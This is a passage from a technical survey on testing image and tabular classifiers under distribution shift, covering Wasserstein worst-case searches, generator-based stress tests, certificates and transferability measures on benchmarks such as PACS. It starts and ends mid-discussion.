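Gradient ascent can't use the error rate directly because its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the tester maximizes a smooth loss and counts errors afterwards. This can waste much of the allowed distance on examples that are already misclassified. The horse at (1, 0) could have reached the boundary with a squared distance of 0.8, but under the smaller penalty on distance the search moved it 4.38, which raised the loss without adding another error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) studies this mismatch and measures the worst-case error itself.

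### What the distance measures

The choice of distance largely determines what kind of shift the search finds. In pixel space, even a mild change to a whole image is a large move. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so brightening them all by 0.1 moves it a distance of 2.8, while the average digit is only 9.21 from a completely black image. Faint noise designed to fool the model can move the image much less, so a search in pixel space tends to find noise instead of a change in camera or drawing style.

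*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) measures distance in learned features instead. It defines the distance between an altered example x and the original x₀ as ½‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖², where g(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The distance is again infinite if the label changes. The ascent still changes pixels, but it is penalized only for changes in the features, so an image can change a lot in colour or texture as long as the network represents it similarly.

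The method was designed for training, so it alternates between finding hard images and training on them. A tester would only search for the hard images and leave the model fixed, so the published results are indirect evidence for using the method as a test. In those experiments, models trained on 10,000 MNIST digits were tested on four other digit collections. Training on images from the feature-space search helped more than training on images from a pixel-space search. On USPS, which is very similar to MNIST, the method reduced accuracy.

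This distance is measured in the features of the model being tested, so the same radius can mean quite different things for two models. For example, doubling every feature and halving the weights of the head leaves all predictions the same but quadruples the squared distance of every move. Measuring distance for both models in the features of a third, fixed network would avoid this, although the result would then depend on which differences that network's features capture.

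A search can also use ordinary image edits. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) chains standard operations, such as changes of hue and brightness, and runs gradient ascent on their settings instead of on the pixels. A penalty on feature distance keeps the edited image recognisable. The tester can read off the settings that caused the failure. Because the search is limited to these operations, it cannot add other kinds of noise, but it also misses any shift that the operations cannot produce.

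In *Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization*, Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues replace the list with a small neural network that redraws the image. Their method, ALT, starts the network from random weights for each batch, then takes a fixed number of steps to increase the classifier's loss, with a penalty that keeps the image smooth. This allows much larger changes of style. However, the number of steps limits the strength of the change without measuring its distance, so if a model still classifies the images correctly after ten steps, the tester can't say within what radius it is safe. The designers of AdvST and ALT, like Volpi and colleagues, built their methods to train models.

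### Generators as search spaces

More recent work uses image generators for testing. A generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, and nearby codes usually give similar images. The tester can search over codes while the generator keeps the results realistic.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) searches for worst cases for models that draw road maps from a car's cameras. Its system, MIRAGE, finds the latent code that reproduces a real driving scene and searches nearby codes for the one that most degrades the map. It holds the road layout fixed and steers the search towards shadows and changes in road texture, so that errors in the map can be attributed to the model.

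*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) searches for failures of image classifiers without access to their internals. It counts the failures and measures their diversity and how far each altered image has drifted from the original. Its method, LATTE, found the most diverse failures on all the datasets tested, including ImageNet. Diversity helps a tester who wants to know what kinds of shift break a model, since a search for the single worst case may return many versions of one failure.

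Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, stay closer to the Wasserstein ball. They train a neural network to map the source distribution to the worst-case one, so it can generate new worst-case samples instead of only altering a fixed set of examples. They propose the method for stress-testing systems such as power grids and medical prediction models, and demonstrate it on synthetic and image data.

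A search that uses a generator can only find images the generator has learned to produce. Zheng and colleagues object that generators trained on the source domain produce images whose styles are still related to that domain. For example, a generator trained only on photos is unlikely to produce sketches.

All these searches assume that the original label is still correct after the alteration, which may not be true. Sinha and colleagues altered a handwritten 8 until each of their models misclassified it. Their own robust model classified its altered digit as a 3, and they remark that its mistakes look reasonable to the human eye. If the digit now looks like a 3, the model is right and the label is wrong. A tester should have people label a sample of the altered images before counting the model's answers as errors.

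### Moving and reweighting together

A new hospital may have both a different scanner and older patients, so a test that allows only moves or only reweighting would miss part of the change. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, give both a price. As in pure reweighting, the weights must average 1. Changing an input from x̂ to x and its weight from 1 to w costs

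$$\theta_1\,w\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\theta_2\,\varphi(w),\qquad \varphi(w)=w\ln w-w+1$$

Labels can't change. The φ shown here corresponds to the KL divergence, and Blanchet and colleagues also give a version for the Pearson divergence. The penalty for moving an example is θ₁, and the penalty for reweighting is θ₂. An infinite penalty rules out that kind of change. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ fixed, at 5 in their experiments, so lowering one penalty raises the other.

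In one example with 200 points in two classes, the goal is to find the smallest change to the data that raises a logistic regression model's loss from 0.1 to 0.5.

| θ₁ (moving) | θ₂ (reweighting) | Cheapest change that reaches the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.2 | A few points near the boundary get very large weights |
| 0.2 | ∞ | Many points move a long way |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Points move moderately, and the weight is less concentrated |

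The search thus fixes the loss and minimizes the shift, where the earlier ones fixed the radius and maximized the loss. Blanchet and colleagues call the minimum cost the model's stability. For a target loss r, its dual form is

$$\sup_{h\ge 0}\Big\{hr-\theta_2\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\,m_h/\theta_2}\big]\Big\},\qquad m_h(\hat x,y)=\max_x\big\{h\,\ell(x,y)-\theta_1\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2\big\}$$

The inner maximum is the familiar climb, at a price of θ₁/h. The new weights are proportional to exp(m_h/θ₂), so examples that the tester can damage cheaply count for more. The algorithm alternates between the examples and h:

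1. Start with the original examples and h = 1.
2. For each example, take several gradient steps up hℓ − θ₁‖x − x̂‖².
3. Compute the new weights and take one step on h. The slope is r minus the weighted loss, so h rises when the loss is still too low and falls when it is too high.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

In the experiments, the weighted loss settled at the target, but that alone doesn't prove the search found the smallest change that reaches it. If the climbs in step 2 stop short of the maximum, m_h is too small and the computed stability is too high, so the model looks safer than it is.

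### The income experiment

Blanchet and colleagues applied the measure to California census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used 2,000 people for training and another 2,000 for evaluation, with 76 features per person, and trained a small neural network with ERM, adversarial training and tilted ERM. Adversarial training uses training examples altered by the penalized climb described above. Tilted ERM minimizes t ln E[exp(ℓ/t)], which gives more weight to examples with high loss.

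In the experiment, the target loss was 3.0, and the penalties for moving and reweighting examples varied. The two robust methods, adversarial training and tilted ERM, were both markedly more stable than ERM. Adversarial training held up better when the penalty for moving examples was low, a setting that represents corrupted data. Tilted ERM held up better when the penalty for reweighting was low, which represents a shift in subpopulations. The same pattern appeared on a health insurance dataset and on records of COVID-19 patients in Brazil.

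This result partly follows from the experiment's design. Adversarial training prepares a model for the same squared-distance moves that the test makes, and tilted ERM uses the same exponential weights. The experiment therefore confirms that the measure responds as it should and suggests that robustness to one kind of shift need not carry over to another, but it gives little evidence about how the models would do in another state. The target loss of 3.0 is also extreme. A model gets that loss when it gives the correct answer a probability of 5%, while a model that gives both answers a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. The test measures how far each model is from collapse, and the ranking could differ for a milder decline.

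A variation of the test lets only one feature change, which shows what a model relies on. With a target error rate of 40%, the researchers found that the models were unusually sensitive to the feature that records whether a person is American Indian. The neural network's accuracy was 82% overall and 72% for the worst-served racial group. Adversarial training on the American Indian feature alone improved the worst-served group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial features did. The sensitivity scores are harder to interpret, because the ascent can set a yes-or-no feature to 0.4, a value no real person would have.

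### Moving a feature to a chosen average

*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) also alters examples within a Wasserstein framework. The tester chooses a new average for some feature, such as age or image brightness, and the method finds the closest distribution with that average. The model does not affect which shift the method selects, so this is not a search for the worst case.

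The smallest change that produces a given simple average has a closed form. To raise the mean age by five years, the method makes everybody five years older. Concentrating the change on a few people would be a larger change, because its size is measured by squared distance. For brightness, the method adds the same amount to every pixel. To compare features with different units, Monteiro and Loubes use a setting τ that runs from −1 to 1 and moves the average from the feature's 5th percentile to its 95th.

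One study tested several models on the Adult Income data, which has 48,842 records, and a small image network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Brightening the pictures changed almost 20% of the network's predictions. It classified fewer pictures as sandals or sneakers and more as ankle boots. Darkening the pictures had little effect. On the income data, changing age or years of education altered nearly 10% of predictions.

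A changed prediction is not necessarily an error. Monteiro and Loubes note that they can't compute accuracy because the altered examples have no true labels. If everyone in the income data becomes older, some incomes should change too. For clothing, it seems safe to assume that a brighter coat is still a coat, but even then the share of changed predictions doesn't determine accuracy. The network was 91% accurate before the change, so if 20% of its predictions changed, its accuracy afterwards could be anything from 71% to 89%.

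The method suits a tester who wants to see how a model responds to a specific shift. It needs only the model's predictions, not its gradients. It can't rule out a more damaging shift of the same size.

### Lower bounds and certificates

The model's risk on any altered dataset within the radius is a lower bound on the worst-case risk, however poor the search was, because the true worst case is at least as bad. A certificate gives an upper bound, so the gap between the two is the most the search could have missed.

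The dual form gives both a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case risk for a given test set. With a radius of 0.1, the horse at (1, 0) can move a distance of at most 0.316. Moving it that far gives a loss of 0.243, which is the lower bound. With the penalty weight γ set to 1, the upper bound is φ₁ + 0.1 = 0.252. The upper bound is valid only if 0.152, the value used for φ₁, is the true maximum. In a deep network, the ascent may stop at a lower peak, which makes φ_γ too small, and the computed upper bound may then fall below the true worst-case risk. The lower bound remains valid either way.

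Sinha and colleagues also extend the bound from a sample to the population it came from. This adds an error term that grows with the complexity of the model class, and they warn that the resulting bound may be too large for security-critical use. They leave this term out of the plots that compare the certificate with measured worst-case losses.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid the climb altogether by measuring shifts in Hellinger distance:

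$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big)^2}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no examples in common. If a model has error e on the source, its error e′ on any distribution within Hellinger distance ρ satisfies

$$e'\;\le\;e+2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\kappa\,e(1-e)}+\kappa(1-2e),\qquad \kappa=\rho^2(2-\rho^2)$$

as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. The tester needs only the error rate, so the size and design of the network don't matter. A version for finite samples holds with 99% probability in their experiments, and they applied it to a large ImageNet classifier. On a synthetic task where they could compare distances directly, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues soon became useless as the shift grew, and it loosened as the network got bigger. The Hellinger bound hardly depended on the network.

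Because the bound is so general, it rises quickly with ρ. For a model with 10% error, it is 20% at ρ = 0.1, 46% at 0.3 and 75% at 0.5. Free reweighting produces exactly these errors at the same distances, so the certificate, like free reweighting, ranks models only by their average error.

The Hellinger ball includes examples that the source never produces, but only as a minority. Suppose 10% of a model's future inputs come from an entirely new domain and the rest from the source. The Hellinger distance is 0.23, and the certificate for the same model is 36%. The model's error on the source is 10%, so even if it gets every new image wrong, its overall error is only 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%. The certificate is higher because it also covers every other shift of that size. If all the inputs come from the new domain, the distance is 1 and the certificate gives no useful bound.

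Other certificates cover different sets of distributions. The one in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) covers all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and the paper demonstrates it on a network with 32 hidden units that reads 8 × 8 pixel digits. For large image models under changes of style, ascent is still the practical option, but it gives only a lower bound.

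## Defining transferability between real domains

The searches described so far keep a model fixed and look for a domain on which it fails. Zhang and colleagues start from a source and a target that both exist, with labelled data from each, and vary the classifier. Write R_S(h) and R_T(h) for the expected loss of a classifier h on the source and the target, and R_S\* and R_T\* for the lowest losses that the classifiers under consideration can reach there. The source is (ε_S, ε_T)-transferable to the target if, for every classifier h under consideration,

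$$R_S(h)-R_S^*\le\varepsilon_S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_T(h)-R_T^*\le\varepsilon_T$$

Transferability means that every classifier that is near-optimal on the source is also near-optimal on the target. With ε_S at 1 percentage point and ε_T at 5, any classifier within 1 point of the best source error must be within 5 points of the best target error, and a single exception makes the claim false.

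In a neural network, the classifiers considered are the possible heads on a fixed featurizer, so transferability is a property of the features. The same photos may transfer to the same sketches with one featurizer but not with another.

### Why every near-optimal classifier has to transfer

Zhang and colleagues admit that it may look too strict to require every classifier that does well on the source to also do well on the target. They keep this requirement because source data alone can't distinguish between two classifiers that perform equally well on the source, even though one may fail on the target.

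D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with similar held-out performance on the source. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, the disease spreads at a rate β and people stay infectious for D days on average. Early case counts grow at the rate β − 1/D, so they can be used to estimate only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1. Early data therefore fit both forecasts equally well, but the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with 1.5%.

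Image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test images can also differ much more on altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict which copies would do better. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

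Underspecification also occurs in linear models. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are nearly interchangeable in the training population, so each model used a different selection of them. The models performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

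A model can also fail because a shortcut helps on the source. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In such cases, the classifiers that do best on the source use the shortcut and fail together on the target, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. The definition of transferability rules out both kinds of failure, as long as some other classifier under consideration would do well on the target.

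These experiments support the concern behind requiring every near-optimal classifier to transfer, but they don't show that the near-optimal set usually contains a disastrous one. Training produces some classifiers far more often than others and may never produce the worst near-optimal one, so requiring every classifier to transfer probably overstates the danger. Changing seeds probably understates it, because 50 seeds explore only a small part of the set, and D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative for that reason.

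A few labelled target examples could narrow the choice of classifier. The "weak modulus of transfer" in Hanneke and Kpotufe's *Help Me Help You* (2024) is the highest target excess risk among classifiers with source excess risk up to ε_S, which is the smallest ε_T that satisfies the definition of transferability. Their "strong modulus" considers only classifiers that also do reasonably well on the target. If some good source classifiers rely on background colour, a small target sample can rule them out, and a large source sample can then be used to choose among the rest.

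However, they prove that when the loss and the set of classifiers are both convex, this gives no better guarantee than using only the more useful dataset. A linear head on fixed features, trained with cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), seems to meet both conditions. In domain generalization the developer has no target data during training anyway, so the argument for "every" still holds.

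### Three transfer measures

To turn the definition into a number, Zhang and colleagues take a set of classifiers Γ and find the largest amount by which target excess risk exceeds source excess risk:

$$M_\Gamma(S\to T)=\sup_{h\in\Gamma}\Big\{\big[R_T(h)-R_T^*\big]-\big[R_S(h)-R_S^*\big]\Big\}$$

Here M_Γ(S→T) is the one-sided transfer measure, and R_S\* and R_T\* are the lowest losses within Γ. The symmetric measure is the larger of M_Γ(S→T) and M_Γ(T→S). The realizable measure is the largest value of |R_S(h) − R_T(h)|, without subtracting the lowest losses. It equals the symmetric measure when both lowest losses are zero.

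Suppose Γ contains only two heads. Head A gets 4% of photos and 10% of sketches wrong, and head B gets 5% and 30% wrong. From photos to sketches, head B has a source excess of 1 point and a target excess of 20, so the one-sided measure is 19 points. From sketches to photos it is 0. The symmetric measure is therefore 19 points, and the realizable measure is 25.

The realizable measure can mislead when one domain is simply harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a perfectly predictable source and a target in which 60% of the examples have random labels. No classifier can get below 30% error on that target, so the realizable measure is at least 0.3. But the same classifier is best on both domains, and moving away from it raises error less on the target than on the source. Excess risk subtracts the unavoidable 30%. If the lowest losses are unknown, the realizable measure is still somewhat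 useful, because the symmetric measure is at most twice as large.

When Γ is the near-optimal set for ε_S, the one-sided measure and the definition nearly coincide. If the measure is at most τ, the source is (ε_S, ε_S + τ)-transferable, provided that Γ contains a classifier that is as good on the target as any outside Γ. Conversely, the measure is at most ε_T if the source is (ε_S, ε_T)-transferable.

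Suppose that on ColoredMNIST, a digit dataset in which colour predicts the label, every near-optimal source head relies on colour and misclassifies most of the −90% domain. The lowest target loss within Γ is then very high, and no head in Γ does much worse, so the measure is close to zero. A tester who reported only the measure would call the features transferable even though every head in Γ fails. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing ε_S so that Γ includes the best target classifier. Reporting R_T\* next to the measure would also expose the problem.

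### The bound on target error

Rearranging the definition of the one-sided measure gives a bound on the target error of any h in Γ:

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+R_T^*-R_S^*+M_\Gamma(S\to T)$$

For head B in the example, this is 5 + 10 − 4 + 19 = 30%, its exact target error.

The last three terms of the bound add up to the largest value of R_T(h) − R_S(h) over Γ, so the inequality means only that no classifier in Γ has a target loss that exceeds its source loss by more than the largest such gap. Computing that gap requires labelled target data, which a tester could use to measure the trained model's target loss directly. The bound is still useful because it covers every classifier in Γ, including those a different training run might have returned.

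### The threshold example

Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that a model can transfer between two very different domains. Each input is a number between −1 and 1. In both domains, negative numbers have the label +1 and the others have the label −1. In the source, 10% of the inputs are negative, and in the target, 90% are. The total variation distance between the domains is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, close to its maximum of 1.

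Each classifier h_t predicts +1 below a threshold t and −1 from t upwards. The threshold t = 0 makes no mistakes on either domain. Moving it left by u misclassifies the inputs between −u and 0, which adds 0.1u to the source error and 0.9u to the target error. Moving it right by u adds 0.9u to the source error and 0.1u to the target error. The two errors therefore differ by at most 0.008 for thresholds within 0.01 of the best one, so the source transfers almost perfectly in that neighbourhood.

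The thresholds with a source error of at most 5% include t = −0.5, which misclassifies 5% of the source and 45% of the target.

| Thresholds admitted | Range of t | Highest target error | One-sided measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.01 of the best | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.008 |
| Source error up to 1% | −0.1 to 0.011 | 9% | 0.08 |
| Source error up to 5% | −0.5 to 0.056 | 45% | 0.40 |
| All | −1 to 1 | 90% | 0.80 |

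The two domains are the same in every row, so whether they count as transferable depends on which classifiers are allowed. That set depends on the type of limit as well as its size. A limit on distance lets the threshold move equally far in both directions, while a limit on source error lets it move nine times as far to the left as to the right, and moving left is what raises the target error.

A 5% allowance is generous here. If a developer keeps only thresholds that correctly classify all of 1,000 source examples, there is a 95% chance that every remaining threshold has a target error below 2.7%. The near-optimal set should reflect the uncertainty that remains after seeing the source data, which may be very small for a simple classifier.

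### Comparison with total variation

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A classifier making a mistake is one such event, so any classifier's error rate can change by at most the total variation between the domains. The realizable measure can't exceed it either. Two domains that are close in total variation therefore always transfer to each other, in the sense that the error rates stay close.

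The threshold example shows that the converse fails for a small Γ. If Γ contains every possible binary classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that total variation is at most twice the realizable measure. (They print a factor of 4 because they leave out the ½ in total variation.)

Their proof allows a classifier to abstain and counts abstaining as an error. The result is false without this assumption, which they call mild. Suppose every label is a coin flip, all source inputs are negative numbers and all target inputs are positive numbers. A classifier that cannot abstain is wrong half the time on both domains, so the realizable measure is 0, while the total variation is 1.

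### Comparison with the HΔH-divergence

An older bound on target error uses the HΔH-divergence, which depends on how often pairs of classifiers disagree. Let H be the set of all classifiers under consideration, and let d be the largest difference, over pairs in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. (This is half the HΔH-divergence in its usual scaling.) Let λ be the lowest value of R_S(h) + R_T(h) that a single classifier can reach. For binary classification,

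$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\lambda+d$$

Unlike λ, d has the advantage of requiring no target labels. The λ term can also be large when class proportions differ between domains, as they do between photos and sketches. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to expect a loose bound on PACS.

They also prove that the transfer bound is never looser than the older one. The older bound holds for every classifier, so the gap between target and source error can't exceed λ + d for any classifier in Γ. The transfer bound adds the largest of these gaps to the source error, so it adds at most λ + d.

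In the threshold example, λ = 0. The thresholds −1 and 0 disagree on 10% of source inputs and 90% of target inputs, so d = 0.8. For a threshold with 5% source error, the older bound gives 85%. The transfer bound gives 45% if Γ contains only the thresholds with source error up to 5%, but 85% if Γ contains every threshold. The improvement here comes entirely from excluding classifiers with high source error. Hanneke and Kpotufe point out that they defined a discrepancy restricted to near-optimal classifiers in 2019, and that Zhang and colleagues later rediscovered it.

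### Estimating the measure from samples

All these quantities use true expected losses, but a tester has only a finite sample from each domain. Zhang and colleagues show that the true measure exceeds the sample estimate by at most 2e_S + 2e_T, where e_S is the largest difference, over all classifiers in Γ, between error on the source sample and true source error, and e_T is the same for the target. Each is doubled because sampling affects both the classifier's own error and the lowest error it is compared with.

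To bound these differences, they use the VC dimension of Γ. This is the largest number of points that the classifiers in Γ can label in every possible way. For binary classification with m source examples and a VC dimension v ≤ m, the source contributes at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2v}{m}\ln\frac{em}{v}}$$

plus a small term for the confidence level. The target contributes the same expression with its own sample size.

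On PACS this bound is useless, even for the head alone, because it is well above 1, which the measure can't exceed. A linear head that separates two classes using 2,048 features has v = 2,049. With paintings as the target, the 7,943 source images give a source term of 2.2. There are only 2,048 paintings, fewer than v, and the version of the bound for that case gives a target term of 2.4. Reducing the two terms to 0.1 in total would take about 75 million images per domain.

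The VC dimension of a whole network can be as large as a constant times WL ln W, where W is the number of parameters and L is the number of layers. A ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million parameters and 50 layers, so this value is about 20 billion times an unknown constant.

Restricting Γ to heads very close to the learned one hardly helps, because the VC dimension stays at about 2,048 however small the neighbourhood. Some possible inputs lie exactly on the learned head's boundary, where the slightest change in the parameters can decide the label either way. The bound has to hold for any distribution, including one that puts all its images on that boundary, though real images are unlikely to all lie there.

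Disproving transferability is much easier because it takes only one bad head. The tester can re-evaluate that head and the learned one on examples the search didn't use, and an ordinary confidence interval is then enough.

### From error rates to a smooth loss

Searching over heads by gradient ascent requires a smooth loss, so Zhang and colleagues also state their results for cross-entropy. If the measure is small for cross-entropy, heads that are near-optimal on the source also have low error rates on the target. The guarantee weakens by the difference between the lowest target cross-entropy and the lowest target error rate, and that difference may be large on a hard target.

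The result requires a loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. Cross-entropy satisfies this with base-2 logarithms but not with natural ones. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability just under ½, it makes an error, so its 0-1 loss is 1. Its cross-entropy is just over 1 in base 2 but only about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

### The Hessian bound

*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains what makes the measure large for two domains when the loss is smooth. The explanation uses the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the head's parameters, which describes how steeply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move in each direction.

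They assume that the same parameters θ\* minimize the loss on both domains, and that both losses are μ-strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least μ in every direction. The argument then has three steps:

1. Strong convexity gives (μ/2)‖θ − θ\*‖² ≤ R_S(θ) − R_S(θ\*). Every head with source excess risk up to ε_S therefore lies within some distance δ of θ\*.
2. Near θ\* the slope of each loss is zero, so the excess risk is approximately ½(θ − θ\*)ᵀH(θ − θ\*), where H is H_S on the source and H_T on the target.
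3. Subtracting the source excess from the target excess leaves ½(θ − θ\*)ᵀ(H_T − H_S)(θ − θ\*), which is at most half of δ² times the spectral norm of H_T − H_S, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

The result is

$$M_\Gamma(S\to T)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\delta^2\,\lVert H_T-H_S\rVert_2+o(\delta^2),\qquad \delta=\sqrt{2\varepsilon_S/\mu}$$

where o(δ²) stands for terms that become negligible compared with δ² as δ shrinks. If the two losses are bowls with the same lowest point, a head can be cheap on the source and expensive on the target only where the target bowl is steeper.

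The published theorem gives the radius as 2ε_S/μ, but step 1 yields the square root of that quantity. An example with one parameter confirms the root. Let the source loss be θ²/2 and the target loss 3θ²/2, so μ = 1, and let ε_S = 0.02. The near-optimal heads are those with |θ| ≤ 0.2. At θ = 0.2 the source excess is 0.02 and the target excess is 0.06, so the measure is 0.04, which the corrected bound matches exactly. With the printed radius of 0.04 instead of 0.2, the bound becomes 0.0016, which is 25 times too small. Zhang and colleagues had already derived the same square root for the distance between two classifiers' predictions. The error doesn't affect the advice to make Hessians similar across domains, but anyone who used the printed formula to set a classifier radius would search a region that is too small when 2ε_S/μ is below 1, as here, and too large when it is above 1.

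The assumptions are a bigger problem. Hemati and colleagues say that a linear head with cross-entropy easily satisfies the convexity condition, but its loss is convex without being strongly convex. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes no prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction and μ is zero. A penalty on the squared size of the weights makes μ positive, but it may still be tiny. With μ = 0.0001 and ε_S = 0.01, the correct radius is about 14 (the printed formula gives 200), and a second-order approximation may be inaccurate that far from θ\*.

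The bound can ignore disagreement between the two domains' labels only because it assumes a shared minimizer, meaning that the same head is best for both. For a linear head with cross-entropy, the Hessian depends on the features and the predicted probabilities but not on the true labels, so two domains with the same images and contradictory labels have identical Hessians at any given θ.

### Moment Alignment

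Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, drop the shared minimizer and allow several source domains. They choose θ\* as a compromise: no other head near it is better on all the sources at once, and among such heads it has the smallest worst-case gradient. Let a_i be the amount by which the loss of θ\* on domain i exceeds the lowest loss there, g_i the gradient at θ\*, and H_i the Hessian. For two domains i and j, the difference between the excess risks of any head within δ of θ\* is at most

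$$(a_i-a_j)+\delta\,\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert+\tfrac12\,\delta^2\,\lVert H_i-H_j\rVert+o(\delta^2)$$

If one head is best everywhere, the first two terms vanish and only the Hessian term remains. Chen and colleagues use the corrected radius, with 2ε_S/μ as the squared radius in their version of the Hessian bound.

The new terms matter most close to θ\*. At δ = 0.1, a gradient difference of 1 adds 0.1 to the bound, while a Hessian difference of 1 adds 0.005. The gradient also depends on the labels, so domains that label similar images differently no longer look identical. These are good reasons to match gradients as well as Hessians when no head suits every domain.

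The published bound for this case also has an overall factor of ½, which appears to be a mistake. The factor would make sense if the reference distribution that represents the sources lay midway between them, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. For example, if two sources have curvature 2 and 3 and the same best head, the reference can be the flatter source. If the target is the steeper one, the measure is ε_S/3, which exceeds the printed bound of ε_S/4.

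To draw conclusions about an unseen target, Chen and colleagues assume that it is a mixture of the sources. They argue that this generally holds, because a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But a developer has only a few fixed sources and can't choose Gaussians to fit the target. For example, no mixture of photos, paintings and cartoons is a collection of sketches. The assumption also removes most of the difficulty, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts, so a head that does well on every source also does well on the target. Chen and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation and note that it may be impossible to verify in practice.

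## Searching for a classifier that exposes poor transfer

A tester can disprove transferability by finding one head that does well on a source domain and badly on the target. Algorithm 1 of Zhang and colleagues searches for such a head by gradient ascent, starting from the trained head. It requires the trained network, labelled images from every source domain and the target, and a classifier radius δ.

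Zhang and colleagues use the target images only to evaluate a finished model, as in an ordinary benchmark. A developer who uses the results to choose between models needs a different unseen domain for the final test.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the featurizer and make a copy of the learned head.
2. Compute the copy's average loss on every domain, including the target. Note which domain has the highest loss and which has the lowest.
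3. Take a gradient step on the copy's parameters to increase the highest loss minus the lowest. This difference is the gap.
4. If the copy is now farther than δ from the learned head, move it straight back until the distance is δ.
5. Recompute the gap. If it is the largest so far, save it along with the losses and accuracies.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

Step 4 projects the copy onto a ball of radius δ around the learned head. With δ = 0.2, a copy at distance 0.25 keeps four fifths of its displacement.

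Step 2 runs every round, so the pair of domains can change during the search, and it doesn't have to include the target. If two sources had the widest gap, the search would expose poor transfer between them. But in all the results that Zhang and colleagues tabulate, the target had the highest loss.

For a linear head trained with cross-entropy, the gradient has a simple form. Let z_q be the value of feature q for an image, p_c the probability that the head gives to class c, and y_c a number that is 1 if the image belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. Hemati and colleagues give the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight from feature q to class c as (p_c − y_c)z_q. If T has the highest loss and S the lowest, the slope of the gap is therefore

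$$\frac{\partial\,\text{gap}}{\partial w_{c,q}}=\mathbb{E}_T\big[(p_c-y_c)z_q\big]-\mathbb{E}_S\big[(p_c-y_c)z_q\big]$$

Suppose feature q responds to grass. If grass in the photos nearly always appears with horses, a larger weight from q to "horse" makes correct answers more confident and lowers the photo loss. If the paintings often show dogs on grass, the same change raises the painting loss. Both effects widen the gap between the losses, so the search increases the weight. The search therefore strengthens shortcuts that work on the source and fail on the target.

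### The published settings

Zhang and colleagues used linear heads throughout, and a ResNet-50 featurizer on PACS. They ran the search for ten epochs with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. The learning rate was the same as in training, 0.00005 on PACS. With batches of 32 images and the epoch length set by the size of the smallest domain, ten epochs take between 400 and 550 steps.

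This is enough to reach the edge of the ball. An Adam step typically changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate, so a head with 14,343 parameters moves at most about 0.006 per step and could cover a distance of 0.2 in about 35 steps. This doesn't guarantee that it reaches the worst point in the ball.

They ran three trials and kept the one with the largest gap between the target and a source. This makes sense when the goal is a counterexample, because the worst head of the three is still a real head. However, the published figures are maxima and don't show how much the trials differed.

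### A worked example

One experiment tested an ERM network trained on photos, cartoons and sketches, with paintings as the target. The search used δ = 0.2, a change of only 0.0017 per parameter if spread evenly over the head.

| | Learned head | Head found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Target loss | 1.327 | 2.449 |
| Best source loss | 0.011 | 0.064 |
| Target accuracy | 74.33% | 63.33% |
| Best source accuracy | 96.11% | 94.91% |

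The published table identifies the best source only by a number, but its accuracies match those for the photos. Setting aside a fifth of each domain for testing gives 334 test photos and 409 test paintings. The head found by the search misclassifies 4 more photos and 45 more paintings than the learned head.

Write ĥ for the learned head and h for the found one. The lower bound on the transfer measure is

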